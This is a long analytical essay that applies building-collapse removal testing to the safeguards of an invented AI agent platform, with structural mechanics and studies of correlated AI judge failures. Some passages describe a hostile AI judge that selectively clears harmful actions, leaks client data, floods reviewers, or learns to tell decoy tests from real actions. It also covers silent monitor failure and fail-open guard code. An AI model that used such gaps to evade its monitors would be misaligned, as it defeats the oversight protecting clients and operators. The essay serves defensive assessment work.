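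The consultants Allott and Lomax proposed scoring buildings instead. Their formula added values for the people inside, the people nearby and society's likely reaction to a collapse, then subtracted values for the type of load and the structure's ability to redistribute load. A score below 0.7 meant class 1 and a score above 4 meant class 3. The government's advisers kept a revised version for buildings that didn't fit the table, so ordinary buildings were still classified by storey count.

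The Defense Department still uses a storey count to decide which buildings need collapse protection, but the count now depends more on how many people use each storey. Its former guidance, *UFC 4-023-03* (2009), applied to buildings of three or more storeys, not counting unoccupied ones. The 2026 criteria count a storey only if it routinely holds more than one person per 430 square feet (40 square metres). The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Clarification of Policies and Guidance Associated with Disproportionate Collapse* (2026) warns that the change will noticeably reduce the use of collapse protection. Teams with projects already well into design may adopt the new criteria only after recording a decision to accept the greater risk.

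### An invented agent platform

Anyone who wants to apply a removal test to an AI service must first list its parts, because it has no storeys or columns. The following example and its figures are invented.

A company runs a platform on which AI agents do office work for 2,000 client firms. They send emails, change records and make payments, for a total of 100,000 actions a day. This total excludes the few actions blocked by a rule layer, which checks for forbidden patterns such as a payment to an unapproved bank account. An AI judge, which is another model, reads each remaining action. It clears 95,000 a day and refers 5,000 to human reviewers, who can handle 6,000 a day.

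The agents run in an isolated environment that connects only to approved systems, and each agent's credentials give access to one client's accounts. The platform logs every action. Operators who see something wrong in the logs can stop all the agents with a shutdown control.

The agents and the judge are versions of the same base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular jobs. That model also writes the short summaries reviewers read before deciding.

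The company's register of removable parts might look like this:

| Part | What the assessor takes away | If it fails open | If it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | The list of patterns and the software that applies it | Forbidden actions go on to the judge | No action proceeds |
| AI judge | The judge model, its instructions and its settings | All 100,000 actions proceed without review | No action proceeds unless a reviewer approves it |
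| Human reviewers | Everyone on the shift | The 5,000 referred actions proceed unread | The 5,000 referred actions wait |
| Isolated environment | The limits on every agent's connections | Agents can reach the open internet | Agents can reach nothing |
| Limited credentials | The service that restricts each agent to one client | An agent can open any client's accounts | Agents can open no accounts |
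| Logging | All records and alerts | Agents act without a record | Agents stop when recording stops |
| Shutdown control | The control and the staff who can use it | Operators cannot stop the agents | Agents stop without an order |

The agents' own training is also a safeguard, but the register omits it because the test assumes it has already failed. If every agent behaved well, the company could lose all seven parts without harm.

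There are only seven parts, so the assessor can remove every one and does not need to select them by exposure, as GSA does. Selecting by exposure would be risky here. An assessor who thought mainly about outside attackers might concentrate on the rule layer and the judge and neglect the isolation, which failed in the Anthropic incidents of 2026 because of a misconfiguration.

### One classifier or one base model

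Software resembles a wall in having no natural divisions. The assessor could remove only the judge, or everything built on the base model.

Even the narrow choice removes both the judge and the reviewers, which the register lists as separate parts. The reviewers see only what the judge refers to them, so if the judge fails open, they have nothing to review.

An assessor who makes the broad choice assumes that whatever misled the judge also misleads the model that writes the summaries. A harmful payment might then reach a reviewer with a summary that makes it look routine. Measurements can show whether models with a common origin fail together, but the assessor has to decide what to remove before those results are available.

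Building codes suggest a way to decide where the removed part should end. A removed length of wall ends at a support. The assessor could likewise extend the removed part until it reaches a safeguard that works differently, such as a fixed rule or a model from another developer. GSA's rule about neighbouring columns uses distance to identify parts that one event might destroy together. For software, a shared base model, supplier or administrator account would be a better guide than distance.

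But the boundary can also be too wide. If the whole platform runs in one cloud account and the assessor removes that account, nothing is left to test and no platform could pass. The cap on wall length prevents a similar problem in buildings, although it excludes larger losses from the test.

A practical compromise is to remove each of the seven parts separately, then add a row to the register for each thing that several of them share. The base model would be the first of these rows and the cloud account another. If the platform can't survive losing the account, the company should at least record that.

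### What "removed" means for software

A column that has gone carries nothing, and its absence is obvious. A software safeguard can also fail while it appears to be working.

A removal test that covers only the judge's absence would miss a judge that still runs but gives wrong verdicts. If the judge's server crashes, the platform receives no verdicts, so it can detect the loss and respond. But if the judge starts making mistakes, perhaps after an update, it could still clear 95,000 actions and refer 5,000, as usual, so the daily totals would look normal. The harmful actions would be among those it cleared, and the reviewers would spend the day on harmless ones. The company could pass the absence-only test by adding an alarm for a crashed server, but that alarm would not go off when the judge made mistakes.

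In the worst case the judge works against its operator, because an outsider controls it or because the model itself pursues some other aim. It could then choose which harmful actions to clear and when. It might also leak clients' actions, since it reads all of them. And it could refer 10,000 harmless actions a day, adding 4,000 to the reviewers' backlog each day. A collapsing floor in a building is similar, since it stops carrying load and adds its own weight to the floor below.

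A demanding test would assume hostility everywhere, but the assessor might then have to consider causes again, because what a hostile judge would do depends on who controls it and how skilled they are. To avoid guessing, the assessor can assume that the part does the most harmful thing its permissions allow. If the judge can read all clients' data and send messages outside the platform, the assessor assumes that it leaks the data. If it can only return the word "clear" or "refer", the assessor only has to consider bad verdicts. This approach also gives the company a reason to restrict what each safeguard can do.

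Silent error seems the right minimum to consider for the rule layer, the judge and the reviewers, since all three can make wrong decisions without anyone noticing. The hostile case matters most for the judge and for staff with powerful credentials. For logging, the assessor should consider false records as well as missing ones.

### Fail open or fail closed

When a part is absent, the platform must either continue without it or stop. A part that silently produces wrong output triggers neither response because the platform receives no signal that the part has failed.

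If the judge fails open, all 100,000 daily actions proceed, including the 5,000 that would have gone to a reviewer. If it fails closed, all 100,000 wait for reviewers who can handle 6,000 a day, and 94,000 are still waiting at the end of the first day. Failing closed can also be unsafe, because managers with 2,000 angry clients may order staff to bypass the judge. An outsider who wanted to disrupt the service could also crash the judge on purpose.

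Stopping an agent can also do harm, for example if it has taken a client's payroll out of one account but not yet paid the staff. The company may therefore need different settings for different actions. Without the judge, agents could continue drafting documents and finish payments they had already started, but not begin new ones. The register should record these settings, and the assessor should check that each part fails as the register states, because a part meant to fail closed may fail open if nobody has tested it.

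### What could replace floor area

Floor area is a useful measure of damage because a designer can read it from a drawing and because it roughly tracks the number of people at risk. No single measure has both advantages for an AI service, but four candidates each have them in part.

**The number of harmful actions executed** is the most direct measure, and a company could set a limit as a number or as a share of each day's actions. But the count depends on how many harmful actions the agents attempt, which depends on the hazard. In a building, by contrast, the weight on a floor is the same whatever destroys the column. To make the count independent of causes, the assessor has to assume a load, say 100 harmful attempts a day, and require that no more than five succeed. A £10 overcharge also counts the same as the deletion of a client's records, unless someone assigns a weight to each kind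 of harm.

**The number of accounts or systems reached** is the measure closest to floor area, because the assessor can work it out from permissions without imagining an attack. An agent with limited credentials can reach one client, but without those limits it might reach all 2,000. A rule modeled on the one for buildings could allow harm to 15% of clients or ten clients, whichever is fewer. Here the limit would be ten.

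Counting clients has the same weakness as counting storeys, because a hospital and a flower shop would each count as one. Harm can also spread beyond the accounts an agent enters. If an agent copies one client's password file and posts it online, it has entered one account but exposed many more. Arup found a similar ambiguity in the guidance on buildings, which did not make clear whether the limit covered only the structural damage or also the floors where the debris landed. An AI rule would have to state whether its limit covers only the accounts an agent enters or also those it exposes.

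**Time to detection.** The agents take about 70 actions a minute. At that rate, if operators detect a failure and stop the agents within ten minutes, the agents can take no more than about 700 actions after it. This caps the damage without an estimate of how many attempts are harmful. The time until the agents stop is a better measure than the time to detection, because detecting a failure doesn't limit the damage until somebody acts on it. It is also hard to know when a silent failure began, unless the assessor caused it in a staged test. If the assessor removes logging, the operators may never detect the failure.

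**Reversibility.** The company could sort actions by how hard they are to undo. Staff can restore a deleted record from a backup in an hour, but they can't recall an email that someone has read. While a safeguard is missing, a rule might forbid any action that would take more than a day to undo. This focuses attention on the worst outcomes, but some part of the system has to sort the actions before they happen, and the assessor may have removed that part. Backups can fail too, so they belong in the register. Some harm also remains after an action is undone. Restoring a patient's record doesn't help if a nurse has already given the wrong dose.

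The measures work better together. Designers could use reach as the main limit and time to stop as a second limit on everything the agents do within that reach. They could then use reversibility to sort the actions these limits cover from those that need a separate rule.

### When one missed action is too many

Some actions need a separate rule because any tolerance would be too high. Suppose one of the 2,000 clients is a laboratory whose agent can order synthetic DNA, and a single order could supply the material for a dangerous virus. The platform might execute one harmful action, in one account, and stop the agent within a minute, which would be a minor failure by the first three measures. The reversibility measure would record that the order can't be undone, but not how bad it was.

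The limit for such an action has to be zero, as it is for partial collapse in the Defense Department's two categories. Structural engineers can check a zero limit by calculating whether any element fails under a set load, but tests of an AI judge only estimate its miss rate. If the judge caught all 3,000 harmful orders in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes that real attempts resemble the test orders, and an attacker would try to make them different.

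The company therefore can't meet a zero limit with safeguards that rely on recognising harm. It has a better chance with safeguards that make the action impossible, such as credentials that don't let an agent place orders. If the laboratory insists on automated ordering, the company could copy the Defense Department's double removal and require that a harmful order stay blocked even if any two parts are lost. If no arrangement passes, the laboratory's own staff should place the orders.

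This also affects how a regulator might divide AI services into classes. It would be better to start with the worst single action that the agents' permissions allow and treat the number of clients as a secondary factor. Clients are as easy to count as storeys, but classifying by their number would put a platform serving only that laboratory in the lowest class.

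## Running the removal test

To run the removal test, an engineer chooses a column and a limit on the damage, then deletes the column from a model of the building and calculates whether the damage stays within the limit. An assessor of an AI service can rarely calculate the outcome, but can switch off a safeguard in a copy of the service and see what gets through.

### The structural calculation

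Published procedures differ in detail but follow roughly the same order. The loads below are those that GSA sets for American federal offices.

1. Set the loads. GSA takes 1.2 times the dead load, which is the permanent weight of the building, plus half the live load, which is mainly people and furniture.
2. Delete the member.
3. Allow for the sudden loss, usually by increasing the load on the bays beside the gap, on every floor above it.
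4. Compute the forces or deformations in the surviving members and connections, and compare them with what each can bear.
5. Delete whatever fails, pass its load to the members around it, and repeat until the structure stands or the damage exceeds the limit.

GSA's rules for new buildings stop at the fourth step because they allow no member to fail. The fifth step matters where a rule allows some floor to fall, as in England. London's 1970 by-laws specified a load for falling debris, but Arup found in 2011 that no current guidance required designers to check a floor against it.

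### A beam that loses its middle column

Suppose two beams, each of length L, meet end to end on a middle column, and every metre of beam carries a load w. If each beam simply rests on its supports, the bending moment, which measures how hard the load bends the beam, is greatest at midspan and equals wL²/8. If the middle column is removed, and we assume the two beams act as one simple span of 2L, the greatest moment becomes w(2L)²/8, or wL²/2, which is four times as large. With 6-metre beams and a load of 20 kilonewtons per metre, it rises from 90 to 360 kilonewton-metres.

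These figures assume that the load settles gently onto the longer span. A sudden loss is worse, as a weight on a spring shows. Under a weight W, a spring of stiffness k comes to rest at a stretch of W/k. If someone releases the weight suddenly, it loses energy Wu as it falls a distance u, while the spring stores ½ku². These are equal at u = 2W/k, so the peak stretch and force are twice their resting values. Applying this dynamic factor of 2 to the beam raises the moment to 720 kilonewton-metres, eight times the original. Arup notes that the factor falls towards 1 as the loss becomes more gradual.

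The neighbouring columns also have to carry more. If similar beams continue on their far sides, the load each column carries from this floor rises from 120 to 180 kilonewtons, even without the dynamic factor.

Few beams have eight times the strength they need, but a real frame can still survive because it can carry load in ways that a simple span can't. Its beams can resist bending at their ends as well as in the middle. If rigid connections at both ends share the moment equally with midspan, no section has to resist more than wL²/4, half as much as in the simple case. But the bottom of the beam above the lost column is now in tension, so the steel reinforcement there has to be continuous. Beams running at right angles can also take some of the load.

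Arching is a second source of strength. A concrete beam tends to lengthen as it bends and cracks. If the structure at both ends holds it in place, the beam carries part of the load in compression, like a shallow arch.

If the beam sags much further, it may hang between the columns like a cable, which engineers call catenary action. The pull on each end is then wL²/(2d), where d is the sag. In the example, the pull would be 1,200 kilonewtons at a sag of 0.3 metres and 600 kilonewtons at 0.6 metres. The beam therefore has to sag a long way before the pull becomes manageable, and its connections must rotate that far without breaking. Arup reports that studies of steel frames typically found that connections couldn't do this, and that frames would probably need arching as well. Floor slabs can hang in a similar way in two directions at once.

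### Static and dynamic analysis

Engineers choose between three main kinds of analysis, depending on how much of this behaviour they need to represent.

A linear static analysis assumes that every member stays elastic and that the load is static. It is quick and easy to check, but it can't represent catenary action or how steel yields and passes load to neighbouring members. Designers usually compensate with a dynamic factor of 2, which tends to make the result very conservative. GSA allows this method only for buildings of ten storeys or fewer, with further limits for irregular ones.

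A nonlinear static analysis lets members yield and sag. The engineer increases the load from zero in small steps. The load still needs a dynamic factor, but a smaller one, because yielding absorbs energy. For steel frames, GSA sets the factor at 1.08 + 0.76/(r + 0.83), where r is the permitted permanent rotation of a joint divided by its rotation when it starts to yield. A frame with no capacity to yield (r = 0) gets a factor of 2.0, and one with r = 6 gets 1.19. Arup warns that similar factors in the Defense Department's 2009 criteria may be too low at large deformations, because the dynamic effect increases again when a frame starts to hang like a cable and stiffens.

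A nonlinear dynamic analysis needs no such factor. The engineer loads a model of the whole building, deletes the column and calculates how the building moves from moment to moment. GSA requires the engineer to remove the column in less than a tenth of the time the bays above take to bounce once. If they bounce once every half second, the removal must take less than 0.05 seconds. This is the most rigorous method, but Arup cautions that it needs specialists and extensive checking.

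### A column-loss study

Structure magazine's *Designing for the Unforeseeable* compares a hand calculation with computer analysis for a five-storey concrete building that loses a ground-floor column. The hand calculation equates the energy that the falling floor gives up with the energy that the beams absorb. If C is the strength of the damaged floor divided by the load on it, and μ is its peak sag divided by the sag at which it starts to yield, then for values of C between 1 and 2:

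μ = C / (2(C − 1))

A floor with C = 2 sags just far enough to yield. At C = 1.5 it sags 1.5 times as far, at 1.2 three times as far, and at 1.05 more than ten times as far. As C approaches 1, the sag grows without limit and the floor falls, unless something the formula omits, such as catenary action, stops it.

In the original design C was 2.6, so the floor stayed elastic. The hand calculation gave a peak sag of 1.1 inches (28 millimetres) and the dynamic analysis gave 1.3 (33 millimetres). The article also reports results for a version with less reinforcement, in which C was 1.5. For that version, the hand calculation gave 2.1 inches and a nonlinear dynamic analysis gave 2.0.

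The two calculations agree well, but they make the same assumptions, including that the column vanishes cleanly and the floor around it is undamaged, so their agreement doesn't show how a real building would behave after an explosion. The article concludes from this agreement that engineers should choose a strength ratio above 1.2 to 1.5 and use the time they save to work on connections and continuous reinforcement. *Alternative Load Path Analysis of a Prototype Reinforced Concrete Frame Building* (Bao, Main and Lew, 2017) makes a similar comparison for a ten-storey frame that lost a corner, an edge or an interior column.

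### Removing a safeguard from an AI service

The AI version of the test takes place in a staging copy, which runs the same software as the real service but is not connected to real clients.

1. Replay a set of labelled cases, which are actions that people have already marked as harmful or harmless, with every safeguard working.
2. Disable one safeguard, or override its decisions.
3. Replay the same cases, and count the harmful actions that take effect and the harmless ones that the service blocks.
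4. Record whether anyone notices the fault, and how long it takes.
5. If the loss overloads or misleads another safeguard, remove that one as well and repeat.

On the invented agent platform, the assessor might replay 1,000 harmful actions that the rule layer doesn't recognise. Suppose 40 take effect when all the safeguards work. The assessor then forces the AI judge to clear every action, and 400 take effect. Limited credentials and the isolated environment block the other 600. The assessor can compare the 400 with the limit the company has set. The test also needs the harmless cases, because a platform that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

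The assessor should also disable the judge in a separate run, because the platform may respond differently to a missing judge than to one that gives wrong answers without signaling an error.

Neither run shows whether the remaining safeguards miss the same cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) sets out to measure this overlap for rules and AI judges.

### Fault injection in agent systems

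In software engineering, fault injection means causing failures deliberately. Chaos engineering, which began at Netflix, is fault injection in a live service to check that the service can cope. Several groups have recently applied these methods to AI agents.

In an early example, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) injected timeouts, usage limits and incomplete responses into the tools that agents used for tasks such as booking travel. Across 1,280 runs, it compared a simple agent design with one that reflected on its mistakes. At one fault level, the simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflective one from 35 of 52. However, Gupta removed no safeguards, and measured whether agents completed their tasks. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also old now.

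In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications, with 25 runs of each type and 25 normal runs. For one type, they overrode the verdict of a guardrail, a safeguard that checks requests, so that it recorded a pass for a request that broke the policy. They then removed the labels from the records of all 275 runs and asked five AI models to identify the fault in each.

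The best model's first guess was right for 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. When a tool had failed, all five models had the right answer among their top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 runs. No model did so in more than one of the 25 runs where the guardrail had been overridden, and their usual answer was that nothing was wrong. Giving a model the record of a normal run for comparison didn't help, because a forged pass looks the same as a genuine one.

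Zhang and colleagues tested diagnosis, so their figures don't show how much harm an overridden guardrail lets through. They also used only five inputs per application for each fault. But the explanation for the guardrail result would also apply to a stronger model, unless that model could determine on its own whether the request broke the policy.

The platform's operators could avoid this difficulty by sending the judge decoys, which are harmless actions made to look harmful. They know in advance that the judge should refer each one. If a working judge misses 5% of decoys and a broken one misses all of them, a working judge would miss four in a row only once in 160,000 sequences of four. By sending one decoy a minute and raising an alarm after four straight misses, the operators would detect a broken judge in about four minutes, after some 280 real actions, and would get a false alarm roughly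 every four months. This assumes that misses are independent and that the judge can't tell decoys from real actions, though a hostile judge might learn to tell them apart.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured which of an agent's actions take effect when the safeguards around them fail. He built a small system in which agents' recorded decisions could add alerts, update tickets and change the status of cases. He ran 7,513 trials on each of two computers, with ten types of fault and several combinations of safeguards. Given 100 actions with invalid authorisation, a version that failed open carried out all of them, and the versions that failed closed carried out none. The simplest version that failed closed was no slower than the one that failed open.

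That contrast largely follows from the definitions of failing open and failing closed, so Xu's results on recovery are more informative. When he interrupted or replayed actions, the simpler versions repeated an action's effect in 117 of 200 trials, while the full version never did. But the full version ran at about a seventh of the speed. It also did not mark an action complete without a stored record of it, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved when he made the record writes fail.

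Xu's authorisation check was an ordinary program rather than an AI judge. His trials included no attackers or human reviewers and reused 96 model responses he had captured beforehand.

Other studies found that agents or their software can keep operating as normal after losing a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines agents that rely on protective services, such as a tool that verifies digital signatures, and reports that many continued unprotected when the service failed. In 78% of the cases where security fell after a fault, the agent still completed its task, so a company that tracked only completed tasks would miss most of these failures.

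*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional safeguard in Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent. The safeguard uses a model to check whether an action complies with a security policy. Five of the six routes through its code allow the action, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later guards fail closed, so they would block the action if the check reported an error. They add no protection against this failure because the code has already turned the error into an approval. An assessor who forced the check to fail would find the problem without knowing what might cause the failure.

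None of this work yet amounts to a removal test of a whole service. Zhang and colleagues overrode a guardrail but didn't count the harm. Xu did count unauthorised effects, but used no AI judge. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes a way to combine fault injection with measures that include how often a system contains an injected fault, but reports no results.

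### What happens when the platform loses its judge

When the judge is working, the platform's reviewers receive 5,000 actions a day and can handle 6,000, so their capacity is 1.2 times their load. If the judge fails closed, they receive all 100,000 actions, nearly 17 times what they can handle, and the ratio falls to 0.06. This is load redistribution, as when a beam passes the load of a lost column to the neighbouring columns.

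The fifth step of the test then applies, because the reviewers may fail too. If they normally spend four minutes on each action, clearing 100,000 a day would leave them about 14 seconds for each. At that speed they might approve almost everything. An assessor would have to assume the reviewers would stop nothing and check what the credentials and the isolated environment could stop without them.

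A sudden loss can make the overload worse, as it does in a building. An agent that gets no answer may submit the same action again. If every agent retried twice, the reviewers would face 300,000 requests a day. The dynamic factor for a spring is at most 2, but a software system has no such limit unless its designers set one.

The backlog from even a short outage can take days to clear. At an even rate, about 4,170 actions arrive in an hour and the reviewers handle 250, so a one-hour outage leaves about 3,920 waiting. If the reviewers have to read all of them, they need nearly four days, because they have spare capacity for only 1,000 a day. If the judge screens the queue first and refers its usual 5%, they need about five hours. The recovery procedure therefore makes more difference than the speed of the repair, and the assessor should test it as well.

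If the judge fails open, none of the day's 100,000 actions reaches a reviewer, although the reviewers have time for 6,000. Only the credentials, the isolated environment and the operators who watch the logs are left to stop harmful actions that the judge would have referred. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, these safeguards have to deal with 100 harmful actions a day.

An alternate load path would need to carry the whole load. A backup judge could provide one only if it referred no more than 6% of actions to the reviewers. If it were more cautious and referred 10%, the reviewers would fall behind by 4,000 actions a day. The assessor can measure the backup's referral rate in advance by replaying ordinary traffic through it.

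Unlike a building, the platform can refuse some of its load, because its operators can pause agents. But they would have to pause 94% of the work to stay within the reviewers' capacity, and some actions are dangerous to interrupt. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses this danger for robots controlled by language models. Its proposed safeguard blocks ordinary actions when a check fails but authorises a few emergency ones in advance, such as stopping or returning to a safe position.

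### The objection from missing mechanics

Engineers can predict how a damaged building will behave without damaging it, because they have validated theories of how structures carry load. Conservation of energy, for example, holds for steel, timber and concrete, and for buildings not yet built. No comparable theory predicts which harmful actions an AI judge will miss or how an agent will behave once the judge is gone, so an AI removal test can only sample how the system behaves with a safeguard removed.

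This objection is serious. In the invented replay, 400 of 1,000 harmful actions took effect. The usual 95% margin of error puts the true rate between about 37% and 43%, but, as with the DNA orders, only if real attempts resemble the test cases. An engineer can reason from one load to the next because, in most structures, a slightly heavier load causes a slightly larger sag. A judge, however, may give opposite verdicts on two actions that differ by a few words.

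*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) notes that fault injection has long been useful for systems that fail because of hardware faults or errors in program logic. It adds that agents can also fail because their reasoning goes wrong in ways that vary from run to run, and that it is still unclear how to adapt the older methods to such failures.

The contrast is less sharp than it appears, because structural engineers also rely on tests. The Department of Defense's *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009) replaced an earlier edition partly because of new test data and models for steel connections, concrete slabs and dynamic factors. Arup still found too little data on how far connections can deform, and described reliably estimating a dynamic factor as "fraught with difficulties". The formula for a floor's sag is also very sensitive to small errors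 in strength when the floor is barely strong enough. The sag is 5.5 times the yield value at C = 1.1 and 10.5 times at C = 1.05, so overestimating the strength by about 5% would roughly halve the predicted sag.

An assessor can also calculate some properties of an AI service, such as the reviewers' backlog and the number of accounts an agent can reach with a given set of permissions. The assessor can often work these out from the configuration and then confirm them with a few tests. The objection applies most strongly to the agents' own behaviour and to safeguards that have to recognise harm, such as the judge and the reviewers. A result that depends on credentials blocking access therefore deserves more confidence than an equally good result that depends on a second AI judge.

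### Replay, staged rollout and live exercises

Better testing can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. The method that takes the least effort is replay, in which the assessor runs the same cases with and without the judge and can attribute most of the difference to the judge's absence. Replaying old incidents after every software update would also show whether a safeguard had weakened.

But the agents chose the recorded actions while the judge was working, so a replay can't show whether they would retry, give up or attempt something else without it. Xu's trials have this limitation because he captured the model responses in advance. Running live agents in the staging copy avoids it, but the agents may recognise that the clients are fake, as newer models recognised Anthropic's simulations of the 2026 incidents.

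A staged rollout applies a change to a small share of real traffic first, so the assessor can observe what agents do instead of guessing. To avoid exposing clients to harm, the company can let the judge keep its veto while recording what the other safeguards would have done without it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a trial on 1% of traffic would encounter about one harmful action a day. That is enough to learn about common harms within a few months, but not about rare ones.

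A small trial can also hide an overload. Suppose the judge fails closed for 1% of traffic. The reviewers receive those 1,000 actions and another 4,950 from the rest, a total of 5,950, which is just within their capacity. At 2% the total is 6,900 and the queue starts to grow. The company could pass the 1% trial and still be unable to handle losing the judge entirely, so it has to calculate or simulate the full load.

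Live exercises test the people as well as the software. The company could make the judge fail closed for ten minutes on a working day, with engineers ready to restore it. About 690 actions would arrive in that time, and the reviewers would handle about 40. The company would learn whether the alarm sounded, who responded and whether a manager tried to bypass the queue. Repeating the exercise at night, without warning the shift, would give a more realistic result.

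Making the judge fail open in the live service is harder to justify, because it could harm real clients. The company could limit the test to actions that staff can easily undo, but it would then learn little about irreversible ones. No such live test would be acceptable for the laboratory's agent that can order synthetic DNA, and replay could cover only the orders that somebody had thought to include.

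## Checking whether safeguards fail together

Suppose the agent platform replaced its AI judge with two identical copies, and both had to approve every action. An assessor who removed either copy would find that nothing changed, because the other would still catch everything it had caught before. The platform would get a perfect result, yet the second copy would add almost no protection, since a harmful action that misled one copy would nearly always mislead the other.

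The removal test takes away one part and assumes that the others keep working as before. That assumption is wrong in a common-cause failure, where several layers fail for the same reason. The reason may be a shared base model, a shared supplier, or a false statement in a prompt, such as the statement to Anthropic's models that they had no internet access.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, splits the failure of two protective barriers into a shared part and an independent part. Let q_cc be the chance that a common cause defeats both barriers, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each fails for its own reasons when there is no common cause. Then:

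chance that both fail = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

If two barriers each fail once in 100 demands and have no common cause of failure, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 demands raises this to about 11 in 10,000. Making each barrier ten times more reliable would then barely help, because the common cause alone accounts for 10 of those 11 failures.

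Programs written separately to the same specification can still fail together, although software engineers once hoped that using separate teams would prevent this. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in the 1980s and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts. People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini note in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that systems combining several versions were much more reliable on average than a single version, though far less reliable than independence would have made them.

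### Measuring the overlap

An assessor can measure how much two layers' misses overlap without knowing why they do. Both layers check the same harmful cases, and the assessor records each layer's results in a column, with a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. The average of each column is that layer's miss rate, p₁ or p₂, and the joint miss rate is the share of cases with a 1 in both columns.

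The symbol φ (phi) stands for the correlation between the two columns. It equals the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, divided by the standard deviations of both columns. A column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When φ is 0, the share of cases that both layers miss is the product of their miss rates. When φ is 1, both layers miss the same cases. When φ is negative, each layer tends to catch what the other misses, so fewer cases get past both than if the layers were independent.

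The better the layers are, the larger the factor by which a given correlation raises their joint miss rate. With φ at 0.1, two layers that each miss 10% of cases miss 1.9% together, about twice the 1% expected if they were independent. Two layers that each miss 1% miss 0.109% together, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if they were independent.

Layers' failures can also be correlated when the layers share no flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to spot and half are hard, and each of two detectors misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 0.01% of the easy attacks and 3.61% of the hard ones get past both, or 1.81% of all attacks. Multiplying the overall miss rates would give an estimate of only 1%.

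### A rule layer and four AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, October 2026) measured this overlap for safeguards much like those on the invented platform. Yang used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them harmful enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were AI judges: three Claude models from Anthropic and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

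The table compares two pairs of safeguards, one made up of the rule layer and a judge, the other of two judges. The values of φ follow from the study's counts.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured | φ | Misses after losing the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) | −0.02 | 13.4% |
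| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) | 0.43 | 10.5% |

An assessor using only the removal test would choose the wrong pair. Each of the two judges misses 10.5% of harmful actions on its own, while the rule layer in the mixed pair misses 13.4% without its judge. If the limit were 12%, the two judges would pass and the mixed pair would fail. But when both safeguards in each pair are working, the two judges let through four times as many harmful actions as the mixed pair.

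Which pair is safer overall depends on how often one of its safeguards is missing. Assuming both pairs lose their better safeguard for the same share of the time, the two judges would let less through only if that share exceeded about 58%. Few companies would run a service with a safeguard missing that often. An assessor therefore needs the joint miss rate of the intact system as well as the result of removing each safeguard.

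These figures count an action as caught if a layer refers it to a human reviewer. This choice made a large difference for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. Yang reports that the choice reversed five of his conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred most. On the invented platform, a referral protects clients only while reviewers have time to read it. An assessor who has removed the reviewers, or found that they would be overwhelmed, should count referrals as misses.

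Under that count, φ ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 for the six pairs of judges and from −0.03 to 0.05 for the four pairs that included the rule layer. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek for two of his three sets of actions, and its φ with each of the other judges was between 0.40 and 0.50. An assessor deciding what to remove along with a failed judge therefore shouldn't assume that another developer's model will be unaffected. That assumption is more reasonable for a fixed rule.

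A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. Yang took each set of three judges, counted the harmful actions that all three missed, and checked how many of these a further layer would catch. Across the four sets, the rule layer caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. When referrals counted as catches, the figures were 31 and 21. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that the judges had missed together. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, still caught nine of the actions that the judges had missed together.

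The good result for the rule layer depends partly on where the test actions came from. The developers had tuned the rules on one set of actions and added rules after seeing failures in another. On the third set, which concerned cloud services and similar systems, the rule layer missed 52.9% of harmful actions. Yang also ran the safeguards on another research team's collection of risky computer commands, and every layer missed most of them. On that collection, the rule layer's overlap with the judges was about midway between none and the maximum possible.

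The seven joint misses are also too few to show whether the rule layer and the judges are independent. They didn't pass the statistical test Yang had planned for establishing independence, so he could conclude only that he had detected no correlation between them.

A company would have to repeat such measurements when a model changes, and it may not know when that happens. In 50 of the 112 batches sent to one judge, the provider used a different model version from the one Yang requested. In 36 of these, only the version recorded with each reply revealed the change. The versions could also differ greatly in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested under slightly different conditions, missed 21. The judges still failed together after Yang changed the versions, so the pattern of overlap may outlast any particular miss rate.

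### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang also converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. He first takes the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of p₁p₂. He then calculates how many independent layers, each with that miss rate, would produce the joint miss rate he measured. If g is the geometric mean, the number is:

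n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

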